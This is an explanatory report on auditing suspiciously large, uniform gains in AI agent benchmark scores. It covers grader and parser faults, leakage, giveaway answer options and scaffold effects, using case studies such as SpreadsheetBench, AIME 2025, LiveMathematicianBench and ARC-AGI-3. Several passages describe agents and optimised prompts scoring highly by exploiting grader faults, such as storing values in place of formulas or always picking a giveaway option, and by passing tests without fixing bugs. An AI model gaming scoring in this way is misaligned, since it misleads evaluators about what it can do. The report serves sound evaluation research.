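# Auditing a suspiciously large and uniform gain in an agent evaluation

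## What stands between an agent's answer and its benchmark score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a terminal or web search. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks that each have a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. They combine the results into one number, usually a percentage, which researchers use to decide whether a new model, prompt or training method is an improvement.

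Sometimes a modified agent scores far above its predecessor on nearly every task, including tasks that its developers had set aside for the final test. The agent may have become much better, or it may have had access to the answers. Its predecessor may have given correct answers in a form that the scoring code could not parse. The scoring code may also be wrong, or the developers may have tuned the agent to the tasks they had set aside. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happens between an agent's answer and the published score.

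### From prompt to percentage

In an invented task, an agent receives a folder of a town's invoices and the question "What did the town pay for one bag of road salt in March, in dollars?" The benchmark stores 42 as the correct answer.

The question is the task text. It reaches the model through a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, so a score can rise because somebody rewrote the scaffold while the model stayed the same. The agent then acts in an environment, which here is the folder and a terminal for opening files. In other evaluations it might be a code repository or a simulated airline booking system. The transcript consists of the agent's messages, its tool calls and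 their results.

When the agent finishes, a parser extracts the final answer from its output, for instance by taking the text between two answer tags. A grader then marks the answer right or wrong. The grader can be a few lines of code that compare two strings, a suite of software tests, or a second language model with instructions for judging. Some benchmarks skip the parser and inspect the environment instead. In Anthropic's example, an agent that reports booking a flight passes only if the reservation exists in the database.

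Last comes the metric, the rule that turns marks on single tasks into the reported score. The simplest metric is the share of tasks that the grader marked right. Since a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, many evaluators run each task several times, and then they have to choose how to combine the attempts. Anthropic describes two common choices. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts, and whose attempts are independent, three attempts give

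pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%, and pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

The two figures describe the same agent but differ by 56 percentage points (pp), so scoring the old agent with the lower metric and the new agent with the higher one would show a very large gain even if the agent had not improved.

The evaluator consists of the environment, parser, grader and metric. The baseline is the unmodified agent's score, and the headroom is 100 minus the baseline, the most that any change could add.

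### A right answer marked wrong, and an empty one marked right

Suppose the agent finds the invoice, reads it correctly and writes "$42". The parser extracts "$42", the grader compares it character by character with "42", and the task counts as a failure. If the developers then add a line to the prompt telling the agent to leave out currency signs, the task counts as a success, and so does every other task on which the agent had been writing a dollar sign.

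In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied agent evolution, in which an automated search improves an agent's prompts, skill files, memory or scaffold while the model's weights stay fixed. The result is called an evolved artifact. For OfficeQA, a question-answering benchmark, the rule they judged most responsible for the gain was to put only the value in the answer tags, without units, currency signs or percent signs. Anthropic reports that a grader on another benchmark rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

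Whether "$42" is the agent's mistake or the benchmark's depends on the task text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a true failure when an agent ignores a format that the user specified. It faults the benchmark when the parser relies on a format that the task never states, such as a parser for a mathematics dataset that assumes the answer begins with "Answer:". Even when the task states the format, an agent that goes from 30% to 60% by dropping dollar signs has learned to follow a formatting instruction, which is useful but isn't the document reading that the test was built to measure.

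Errors in the other direction can be just as large. The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and 38% of the tasks in its airline section are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the agent should refuse. The grader counts such a task as a success if the booking database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried an agent that returned empty responses. It scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

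Zhu and colleagues use such cases to separate two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the evaluator reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The two overlap in practice, and they classify the τ-bench case as a failure of task validity in one place and as a breach of their outcome checks in another. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

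### Why a gain on held-out tasks normally counts

Developers improving an agent usually divide the tasks into three sets. They revise the agent based on its results on the training tasks, then use the validation tasks to choose among the resulting versions. They use the held-out tasks only at the end, to judge the change. In the SpreadsheetBench experiments of Zeng and colleagues, for example, the search had 39 validation tasks, and the final comparison used 281 held-out tasks.

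The tasks are divided because scores on the first two parts can rise without any general improvement. A prompt revised against the training tasks may come to contain advice, or even answers, that fit only those tasks. On the validation tasks, whoever picks the best of twenty versions tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Neither effect should carry over to tasks that weren't used to revise or choose the prompt, so researchers normally accept a gain on these held-out tasks as evidence that the change generalises.

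The something need not be ability, however. Let c be the share of tasks on which the agent reaches a correct answer, r the share of correct answers that the evaluator rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The expected score is then

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)f.

Suppose c is 60%, f is zero, and half of the correct answers contain a dollar sign that the grader cannot handle, so r is 50%. The agent scores 30%. A new line in the prompt removes the dollar signs, r falls to zero, and the score doubles to 60% although c is unchanged. Since the same parser and grader usually score all three parts of the benchmark, r also falls on the held-out tasks, and the score there rises by the same 30 pp. Holding tasks out does not protect against a grader fault that both splits share. Zeng and colleagues found this pattern in real benchmarks, where most of the large gains on held-out tasks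 disappeared once they repaired the grading.

### From leaked test sets to agents with tools

Researchers worried about held-out tests before there were agents, and for a long time their main concern was leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its prediction target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Because the relationship does not hold in the world that the scientific claim is about, the model usually looks better than it is. They gathered 22 papers, covering 17 fields from medicine to political science, that documented such errors in a total of 294 studies. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30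 fields, covering 648 affected studies. These totals are lower bounds and don't show what share of studies have leakage. Different fields use different names for the same error, which made a systematic search difficult, and most of the reviews checked only the text of the studies, not their code.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types under three headings:

- The researchers did not keep training and test data apart. Some had no test set at all, while others selected the model's inputs with the test data in view or had duplicates on both sides.
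- The model used an input it had no business using. One study predicted high blood pressure from, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test data did not represent the cases that the claim was about, as when a study meant to cover new patients tested its model on further samples from patients in the training set.

Their own case study was on civil war prediction. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. All of these results failed to reproduce because of leakage, and after correction the complex models were not substantively better.

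Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this research with modelling competitions, in which an impartial third party withholds the test data until the end. Public agent benchmarks are often closer to the research setting, since both the tasks and their solutions may be on the web. Unlike a conventional prediction model, an agent can also search for the answers during the test. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that it should not have had during the test. This can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model and its answers cannot have been in the training data.

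Grading also became harder. A conventional classifier produces a label, which is trivial to check, but an agent may produce free text, edited files or a working program, and somebody has to write special code to judge each of these. In a software example from CAISI, the evaluator wants the agent to fix a bug, but the grading function only checks that the code passes certain tests, and agents sometimes pass the tests without fixing the bug. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide published in January 2026, described consistent practices for such evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

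### Four families of fault

Four kinds of fault can produce a false gain: leakage, answer encoding, metric or grader error, and tuning to the held-out tasks. They arise at different stages, and holding tasks out helps against few of them.

| Fault | Where it enters | Does holding tasks out protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time leakage | The model's training data | Only if the held-out tasks and answers stayed out of that data |
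| Run-time leakage | The environment, during the test | No, if the agent can reach the held-out answers |
| Pipeline leakage | The prompt, scaffold or evaluator | No, if the same code serves every split |
| Answer encoding, as a required form | The parser or grader | No, if every split has the same format rule |
| Answer encoding, as a giveaway | The task text | No, if the authors wrote every split the same way |
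| Metric or grader error | The grader or metric | No, if every split shares the error |
| Tuning to held-out tasks | Development, before the final test | No: the tasks are no longer held out |

Leakage in agent evaluations takes three forms, and *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that each needs its own kind of evidence. Training-time leakage means that test tasks or their answers were in the model's training data. To show that this was even possible, an auditor has to establish that the tasks and solutions were public, could be matched to each other, and appeared early enough to be in that data. Run-time leakage means that the agent finds the answer during the test, on the web or in its environment. A search tool, a searchable phrase in the prompt and an unblocked route to the answer make this possible, but only a record of the run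 can show that it happened. A sealed rerun, with the known routes closed, can then measure how much the score depended on them. Pipeline leakage means that the prompt, scaffold or evaluator itself gives the agent the answer, and the evidence is in a particular version of the code.

Yang and colleagues applied this scheme to nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, assessing three routes for each. The auditors could not declare any of the 27 routes closed. They required complete evidence to call a route closed and recorded missing evidence as "unknown", so the lack of a "closed" verdict does not show that a route was open. A firmer finding is that four of the nine configurations had confirmed incidents, all of them pipeline leakage. The incident verdicts still involved some judgement, since the two coders agreed on only four of the nine before discussing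 their differences.

Answer encoding has two senses. In the first, the evaluator credits an answer only in a certain form, as in the "$42" case. In the second, the form of the task gives the answer away. For example, Zeng and colleagues found a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark in which 85 of the 177 questions offered the option that another choice is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option was the right answer in all 85. An agent that learns to pick it will do well on held-out questions without reading any mathematics.

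Metric or grader error covers the evaluator's remaining faults, such as software tests that miss a bug or a metric that does not suit the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the choice of metric as a separate issue from leakage, and mention the use of accuracy on imbalanced data. If war breaks out in 2% of cases, a model that always predicts peace is 98% accurate. The line between this category and answer encoding is partly a convention, since a grader that rejects "$42" is also faulty. These errors do not always raise the agent's score. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had broken because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Such an error can still produce a false gain if it lowers the baseline's score and the new version works around it. The direct test is a repaired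 evaluation, which corrects the known fault and scores both versions again.

Tuning to the held-out tasks can produce a false gain even when all the code is correct. A team that scores thirty versions of its agent on the held-out tasks and publishes the best has used those tasks for validation, and an automated search can do the same much faster. The remedy is to write or collect fresh tasks after the system is final, using none that were scored during its development. This corrects only for the tuning. If the old grader accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, fresh tasks scored by the same grader can show the same false gain.

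## What the size and evenness of a gain can show

Whether a gain of 30 percentage points could be luck depends on how much an agent's score varies when its ability stays the same. Few papers measure this variation.

### Gains that chance can explain

Zeng and colleagues separated two sources of variation in the score of an evolved artifact. If somebody tests the same artifact twice, the model takes different steps each time and the score changes. The variance of this evaluation noise is σ². If somebody repeats the whole search, it produces a different artifact, which may be better or worse than the first. The variance in the artifacts' true quality from run to run is τ², where true quality means the average score over many repeated tests. When one run of the search produces an artifact and one test scores it,

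variance of the score = σ² + τ².

The claim that one particular prompt beats the old prompt depends only on σ², but the claim that one search method beats another depends on both terms, because each run of a method produces a new artifact.

To measure the two terms, Zeng and colleagues did 1,030 independent runs with seven search methods and six models, and tested most of the resulting artifacts 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks. The standard deviation σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 pp, and τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 pp. A single run tested once typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 pp, depending on the benchmark.

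The improvements that researchers report are often about this small. In 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 pp. None of the results came with a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run. The number of independent runs per method needed to detect a true difference Δ is

N ≥ 2 · ((z₁ + z₂) / Δ)² · (τ² + σ²).

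Here z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the typical standard deviation was about 4.1 pp, so a 3.4 pp difference requires 2 × (2.80/3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23 runs. The last column of the table shows how much the number of runs falls if the researchers test each artifact many times, which removes most of σ² but leaves τ² unchanged.

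| Benchmark | Runs for 1.2 pp | Runs for 3.4 pp | Runs for 6.6 pp | Runs for 3.4 pp, many tests per artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

With one run per method, a Terminal-Bench results table identifies the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

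Chance is a poor explanation for a 30 pp gain, provided that nobody chose the artifact for its score on those same tasks. Even at the largest σ that Zeng and colleagues measured, 4.5 pp, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 4.5 × √2 ≈ 6.4 pp, so 30 pp is more than four standard deviations. Claims about a search method need more care, because in the most erratic case, where τ was 12.3 pp, the formula requires three runs per method even for a difference of 30 pp.

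A gain that isn't due to chance can still come from a faulty grader. "True quality" in this model is the average score from the evaluator in use, so if the grader rejects every answer with a dollar sign, that error is part of the average. More runs will estimate that average more precisely, but they won't remove the error.

### Why a scoring fault produces an even gain

If the grader never credits a wrong answer, the score formula from the previous section reduces to a·q, where a is the agent's true accuracy (c in that formula) and q = 1 − r is the share of its correct answers that the grader credits.

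In an invented example, two benchmarks have the same format rule. The agent's true accuracy is 80% on the first and 60% on the second. The grader initially credits half of the correct answers on each, and a new line in the prompt raises that share to 95%.

| True accuracy a | Score at q = 0.50 | Score at q = 0.95 | Gain | New score ÷ old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 76% | 36 pp | 1.9 |
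| 60% | 30% | 57% | 27 pp | 1.9 |

Both scores rise by the same factor, 0.95/0.50, because *a* cancels out of the ratio. The agent is no better at either benchmark. The gains in percentage points differ, so a developer who looks for equal percentage-point gains could miss the pattern.

These values of q are realistic. On SpreadsheetBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 35.3% with the released grader and 69.4% after Zeng and colleagues repaired the grader, which implies a q of about 0.51. With an evolved artifact, the two scores were 73.7% and 75.3%, which raises q to about 0.98.

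The first row also shows when the size of a gain alone can prove that some of it didn't come from ability. An agent that already solves 80% of the tasks can improve by at most 20 pp, so at least 16 of the 36 pp must come from something else. But the developer sees a baseline of 40%, which seems to leave room for a 60 pp gain, and will learn about the 80% only by repairing the grader.

Automated searches are especially likely to find gains of this kind, because a habit that the grader rewards on most tasks is easier to detect in noisy results than a change that helps on only two or three. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest reported gains and traced most of them to such a habit.

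A gain on several benchmarks may be weaker evidence than it looks if their parsers share a fault. Suppose any one parser has a 10% chance of containing a fault that the new prompt happens to avoid. If three benchmarks have separate parsers with independent faults, the chance that all three gains arise this way is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the three share one parser, the chance is still 10%, so the second and third benchmarks don't help rule out a parser fault. Separately written parsers can also share a fault, for example if each compares the answer with the reference character by character.

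### What results on single tasks add

A real improvement in ability should usually produce a different pattern of gains across tasks than a repaired format does. One simple way to model a real improvement is to add 1 to the logit of every task, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. This multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so a task with a 50% chance of success goes from odds of 1 to odds of 2.72, or a 73% chance.

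The next table, also an illustration, compares this improvement with the scoring fault above on three tasks that the agent truly solves on 5%, 50% and 95% of attempts.

| True success rate before | Score change if ability rises by one logit | Score change if only q rises from 0.50 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% → 12.5% | 2.5% → 4.8% |
| 50% | 50% → 73% | 25% → 47.5% |
| 95% | 95% → 98% | 47.5% → 90% |

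The improvement in ability raises scores most on tasks of middling difficulty, because hard tasks remain hard and easy ones have little room to improve. The scoring fault has its largest effect on the easiest task, where the agent gave the most correct answers that could be wrongly rejected. A plot of each task's new score against its old score makes the two easy to tell apart. Under the logit model, the points form a curve that bulges above the diagonal and rejoins it at both ends. Under the scoring fault, they lie on a straight line from the origin with a slope of 1.9, and no task has an old score above 50%. If the baseline fails about half the time even on trivial tasks, some of the rejected answers are worth reading.

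Such a plot needs repeated attempts at each task, since a single attempt can only score 0 or 100%. Even with eight attempts, the standard error for one task can be as high as 18 percentage points, so grouping similar tasks is usually better.

Grouping also helps when a fault affects only some kinds of answer. If the grader rejects dollar signs, scores on price questions may go from zero to nearly full marks while scores on date questions don't change. Zeng and colleagues found a difference of this type on SpreadsheetBench with AHE, a method that rewrites the agent's own scaffold. The average gain for two models was about 8 pp, which didn't show that the gain was 11 to 13 pp on the 151 tasks that asked for a spreadsheet formula and only 3 to 4 pp on the other 130. The grader compared values, so an agent could pass a formula task by writing the computed value into the cell.

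These patterns are only clues, because a real improvement need not follow the logit model. An agent that gains a working PDF reader may start solving every task with a PDF and improve on nothing else. Very large improvements also shrink the differences in success rate between tasks. If ability rises by three logits, success rates of 5, 50 and 95% become about 51, 95 and 99.7%. Once the new version solves nearly every task, its results contain little information about why it improved.

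### A large rise that was mostly real

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, 48 of them private. When Tier 4 was announced in July 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had solved 3 of the 48 private problems (6.25%), according to the Manifold forecasting market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on a corrected version of the set, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied.

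A rise of about 82 percentage points in less than a year would justify suspicion, and the benchmark did have serious faults. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed Tier 4 problems in June 2026. Digital Applied gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the difference to the corrected problems. That comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources and dates. The old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. The correction can therefore explain nearly the whole difference only if the model solved every corrected problem. Luck or different settings may also have contributed.

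By the same arithmetic, the correction can explain only part of the longer rise. Even if o4-mini had also solved all 12 of the corrected problems in 2025 and received no credit for them, its corrected score would be 15 of 41, or 37%, which is still about 51 percentage points below Fable 5's.

Leakage was also a reasonable worry, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had owed their scores to leaked solutions, they should have done worse on the withheld problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 55% of the withheld Tier 4 problems and 25% of the others. Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant with so few problems, and on the easier tiers the model did somewhat better on the problems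 that OpenAI had. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Anthropic's models, which had no such access, improved just as quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 reached 88% only months after its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored below 10%. These two scores also come from different versions of the benchmark, but the same limit on what the correction could add applies.

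The rest of the gain may not all come from better mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that the token budget, the amount of text a model may process per problem, was raised tenfold in November 2025, after models had increasingly been running into the old limit. A larger budget lets a model use ability it already had, and nobody has published the 2025 models' scores on the corrected problems under the new budget. Still, neither the corrected problems nor OpenAI's access comes close to explaining the whole rise, and the models' progress on the withheld problems is good evidence that most of it was real.

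### One model, two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent must work out both the rules and the goal. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published results for it with two scaffolds in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

The harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one step to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

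| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, changing the scaffold raises the score by between 36 pp (at maximum effort) and about 80 pp (at low effort), with no change to the model's weights. The model played much better when it could keep its own reasoning, and there is no sign that a grader had rejected correct moves or that the second scaffold contained solutions.

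OpenAI had already seen the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes, retained reasoning and compression.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar case on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, but found no fault in the scoring there. Two search methods that rewrite scaffolds raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 pp. The original agent had kept only the last two steps of its history, and a run that changed only this setting gained 29 pp. The gain was real, since the agents completed more tasks, but it came from undoing one poor choice in the baseline. It would be a mistake to expect a similar gain for an agent that already keeps its full history.

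Whether such a gain counts as progress depends on the claim. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and it now reports both results with separate labels. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 percentage points over Sol. The other 37 or so points in the reported gap came from the scaffold and the reasoning setting.

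A large and even gain is a good reason to start an audit, but a faulty parser, a better scaffold or a better model could each produce one. To find out which is responsible, the auditor has to change one at a time and measure the gain again.

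## Experiments that repaired the grader and measured the gain again

Zeng and colleagues tested some of the largest gains in research on agent evolution. They added one sentence to the old agent's instructions to see how much of the gain would appear. They also corrected the faults they found in the scoring and regraded the old and new versions.

Their audit covered twelve benchmarks. Six come from *GEPA* (2025), which introduced a prompt-rewriting method of the same name. AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math test mathematics, HotpotQA and HoVer require the agent to find several Wikipedia articles, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In PUPA, the agent must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details. Three more come from *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026): LiveMathematicianBench, SearchQA (trivia questions with search results attached)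 and DocVQA (questions about images of documents). For these nine benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues tested the prompts and skill files that the original researchers had released. For the other three, ALFWorld, SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA, they used artifacts from their own runs.

Zeng and colleagues tested each artifact with three models, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but left DeepSeek out of DocVQA because it can't read images. The released artifacts usually produced smaller gains with these models than with the ones their developers had optimised them for, but the largest gains were close to the published ones. On SpreadsheetBench, Shen and colleagues had reported gains of 36 to 45 percentage points with four GPT-5 models, and Zeng and colleagues measured gains of 29 to 38 points with their own artifacts.

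### One sentence in place of a whole prompt

An evolved artifact may contain dozens of instructions, and a large gain could come from many of them or from one. Zeng and colleagues had a language model review each instruction in the artifacts and flag any that might explain the gain. They checked the flagged instructions by hand, wrote the most likely one as a single rule, and added it to the baseline agent's prompt. They did not revise the rule after seeing the result.

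In 27 model-benchmark pairs, the full artifact had gained more than 3 pp and there was a rule to compare it with. Adding only that one-sentence rule to the baseline recovered a median of 90% of the gain, but the results varied widely. In nine pairs, the baseline with the rule scored higher than the full artifact, and in seven, the rule recovered about half of the gain or less.

A gain can be real even when a one-sentence rule recovers a high share of it. On PUPA, the rule told the agent to replace personal details with general descriptions, and it recovered between 90% and 108% of gains of 10 to 18 pp. PUPA tests whether the agent leaves out personal details, and Zeng and colleagues found no fault in its scoring, so the agent really did improve. To distinguish such a case from one where the grader rejects dollar signs, an auditor has to check what the rule does and correct the grader if it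 has a fault.

### The same outputs under a corrected evaluation

Zeng and colleagues found faults in eight of the twelve benchmarks, either in the original scoring or in the version that came with an evolution method. The table gives the range of gains across models before and after the repair.

| Benchmark | Fault | Repair | Gain as released (pp) | Gain after repair (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
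| SpreadsheetBench | Grader reads formula cells as empty | Recalculate the workbook first | 28.6 to 38.4 | 5.7 to 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Parser accepts only a bare integer | Check for mathematical equivalence | −0.5 to 55.3 | −0.2 to 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One option is correct wherever it appears | Score only the other questions | 27.1 to 36.8 | −1.7 to 0.0 |
| DocVQA | Grader wants a nearly exact string | Grade by meaning | 14.1 to 21.0 | −0.7 to −0.2 |
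| HotpotQA | Grader wants an exact string | Grade by meaning | 6.7 to 23.3 | 5.5 to 7.6 |
| OfficeQA | Prompt lacks the official format instruction | Restore the instruction and official grader | 3.3 to 21.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| SearchQA | Grader wants an exact string | Grade by meaning | 4.4 to 11.5 | −0.1 to 1.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | Grader wants a particular format on some problems | Check for mathematical equivalence | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.2 to 1.3 |

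The meaning-based grader accepted an answer if it matched the reference exactly or if two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, both judged it correct. The models received only the question, the reference answer and the agent's extracted answer.

Across the 22 pairs with a repaired score, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 pp. These pairs come only from benchmarks with a known fault and exclude the four benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues found nothing to repair. If those four keep their reported gains, the median over all 34 pairs falls from 11.5 to about 2.9 pp, which is a less extreme drop but still removes most of the gain.

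### Formulas that the grader read as blanks

In SpreadsheetBench, the agent receives a workbook and a request and writes code that edits the workbook. A saved formula cell normally contains both the formula and its latest result, but the Python library openpyxl writes only the formula. The result is missing until a spreadsheet program recalculates the file. The released grader did not recalculate files, so it read an answer cell with a correct formula written this way as blank and marked the task as failed.

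GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% on the released benchmark without the evolved artifact and 64.6% with it. The baseline scored 62.5% when given one added rule, to write computed values and never formulas. Zeng and colleagues then recalculated every workbook with LibreOffice, as the benchmark's official evaluation does, and the baseline scored 58.0% and the evolved version 64.7%. The repair reduced the gain from 31.1 to 6.7 percentage points, so about 24 points of the original gain had come from the grader.

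Other optimisers also produce this rule. *SkillSpec* (2026) prints a skill file that GPT-5.4 rewrote in its first round on this benchmark, and the new version includes an instruction to calculate the formula in Python and store the resulting value. All eight searches that Zeng and colleagues ran with SkillOpt-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano found the same rule.

Shen and colleagues had explained their gains differently, counting SpreadsheetBench among the reasoning tasks and crediting edits that "directly resolve logical and algorithmic deadlocks". But their results contain a hint of the fault. Before any optimisation, GPT-5.5 scored 37.4%, below the much older GPT-4o at 44.1%. The method then raised GPT-4o's score by only 5.7 pp, compared with 36 pp or more for the GPT-5 models. This would make sense if GPT-4o wrote plain values more often from the start, although neither paper tests that.

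Writing values instead of formulas can also make the agent less useful. *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) scores each solution by running it on several spreadsheets with the same layout but different contents, so an answer fitted to one file fails on the others. A script that computes a total and stores it as a number can pass this test, but a user who asked for a formula gets a cell that won't update when the data change.

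Even the roughly 6 percentage points that remained after the repair are doubtful. Some formulas use functions that LibreOffice cannot evaluate, so an agent that writes values still has an advantage, which Zeng and colleagues put at about 6 points. *SheetAlign* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that recalculates the workbooks in Microsoft Excel before the final comparison. Grading the same workbooks that way would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the limits of LibreOffice.

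### A gain larger than the room for improvement

AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers. The released parser accepted only a bare integer, so it marked a correct number inside typesetting commands as wrong. GPT-5.4 nano scored 32.0% with its original prompt and 87.3% with the prompt from GEPA. A single rule about the answer format produced a score of 86.7%. With the parser repaired, the original prompt scored 85.8% and the GEPA prompt 87.7%, a difference of about half a problem.

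The repaired baseline shows that most of the gain was false, even without reading the prompt. It leaves only 14.2 pp of headroom, so at least 41 of the 55.3 points gained came from the scoring. Before the repair, the headroom had seemed to be 68 pp.

The reported gain exceeded the repaired headroom in six of the 22 pairs, though in one of them, HotpotQA with GPT-5.4 nano, the 0.3 pp difference is too small to be meaningful. A gain that fits within the headroom may still be false. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4 nano had 42 pp of headroom after the repair, more than its gain of 31 pp, yet most of that gain came from the grader. The argument also assumes that the repaired grader is right. If it accepts wrong answers, it overstates the baseline and understates the headroom. This risk is minor when the answers are whole numbers but larger when a language model judges free text.

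The same parser affected the three models differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 96.5% under the released evaluation and 96.7% under the repaired one, so the parser could already read nearly all of its correct answers, and the GEPA prompt added nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 11.5% as released, against 80.3% after the repair, so the parser had credited about one in seven of its correct answers. Luna reached 51.0% with the GEPA prompt and 69.3% with the one-sentence rule. The rule did better because it removed more of the formats that the parser couldn't read. Luna was 85 points behind DeepSeek on the released benchmark and about 16 points behind after the repair.

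### The option that was always correct

LiveMathematicianBench turns theorems from recent papers into questions with five options, where the task is to pick the strongest statement that can be proved. Some questions include the option that another choice is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and this option was right every time it appeared. One such question is based on a theorem about flows on graphs, but the theorem itself is not among the options. One option weakens its conclusion, two go beyond the theorem, and one drops a necessary condition, so only the "stronger result" option remains.

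The option appears in 46 of the 106 test questions. Someone who always chose it, and guessed at random on the other 60, would expect to score (46 + 60 × 0.2) / 106 ≈ 55%. With the skill released by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano rose from 29.0% to 56.1%. Nano got 47.9% of the other questions right, so it was not guessing on them, but it is possible to reach a similar overall score without doing any mathematics. Shen and colleagues had reported 55.7% for nano and pointed out that this beat the 54.0% scored by the larger GPT-5.4 with an older optimisation method.

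Here the grader marks each answer correctly but the fault is in the questions, so Zeng and colleagues scored only the 60 questions without the option.

| Model | All 106 questions, before → after | 60 questions without the option, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 29.0% → 56.1% | 49.6% → 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% → 68.4% | 54.6% → 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0% → 73.8% | 60.8% → 59.6% |

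The two columns also imply how the models did on the other 46 questions. Without the skill, they answered roughly 2%, 18% and 6% correctly, in table order, while random guessing would give 20%. With the skill, they answered 67%, 86% and 92% correctly.

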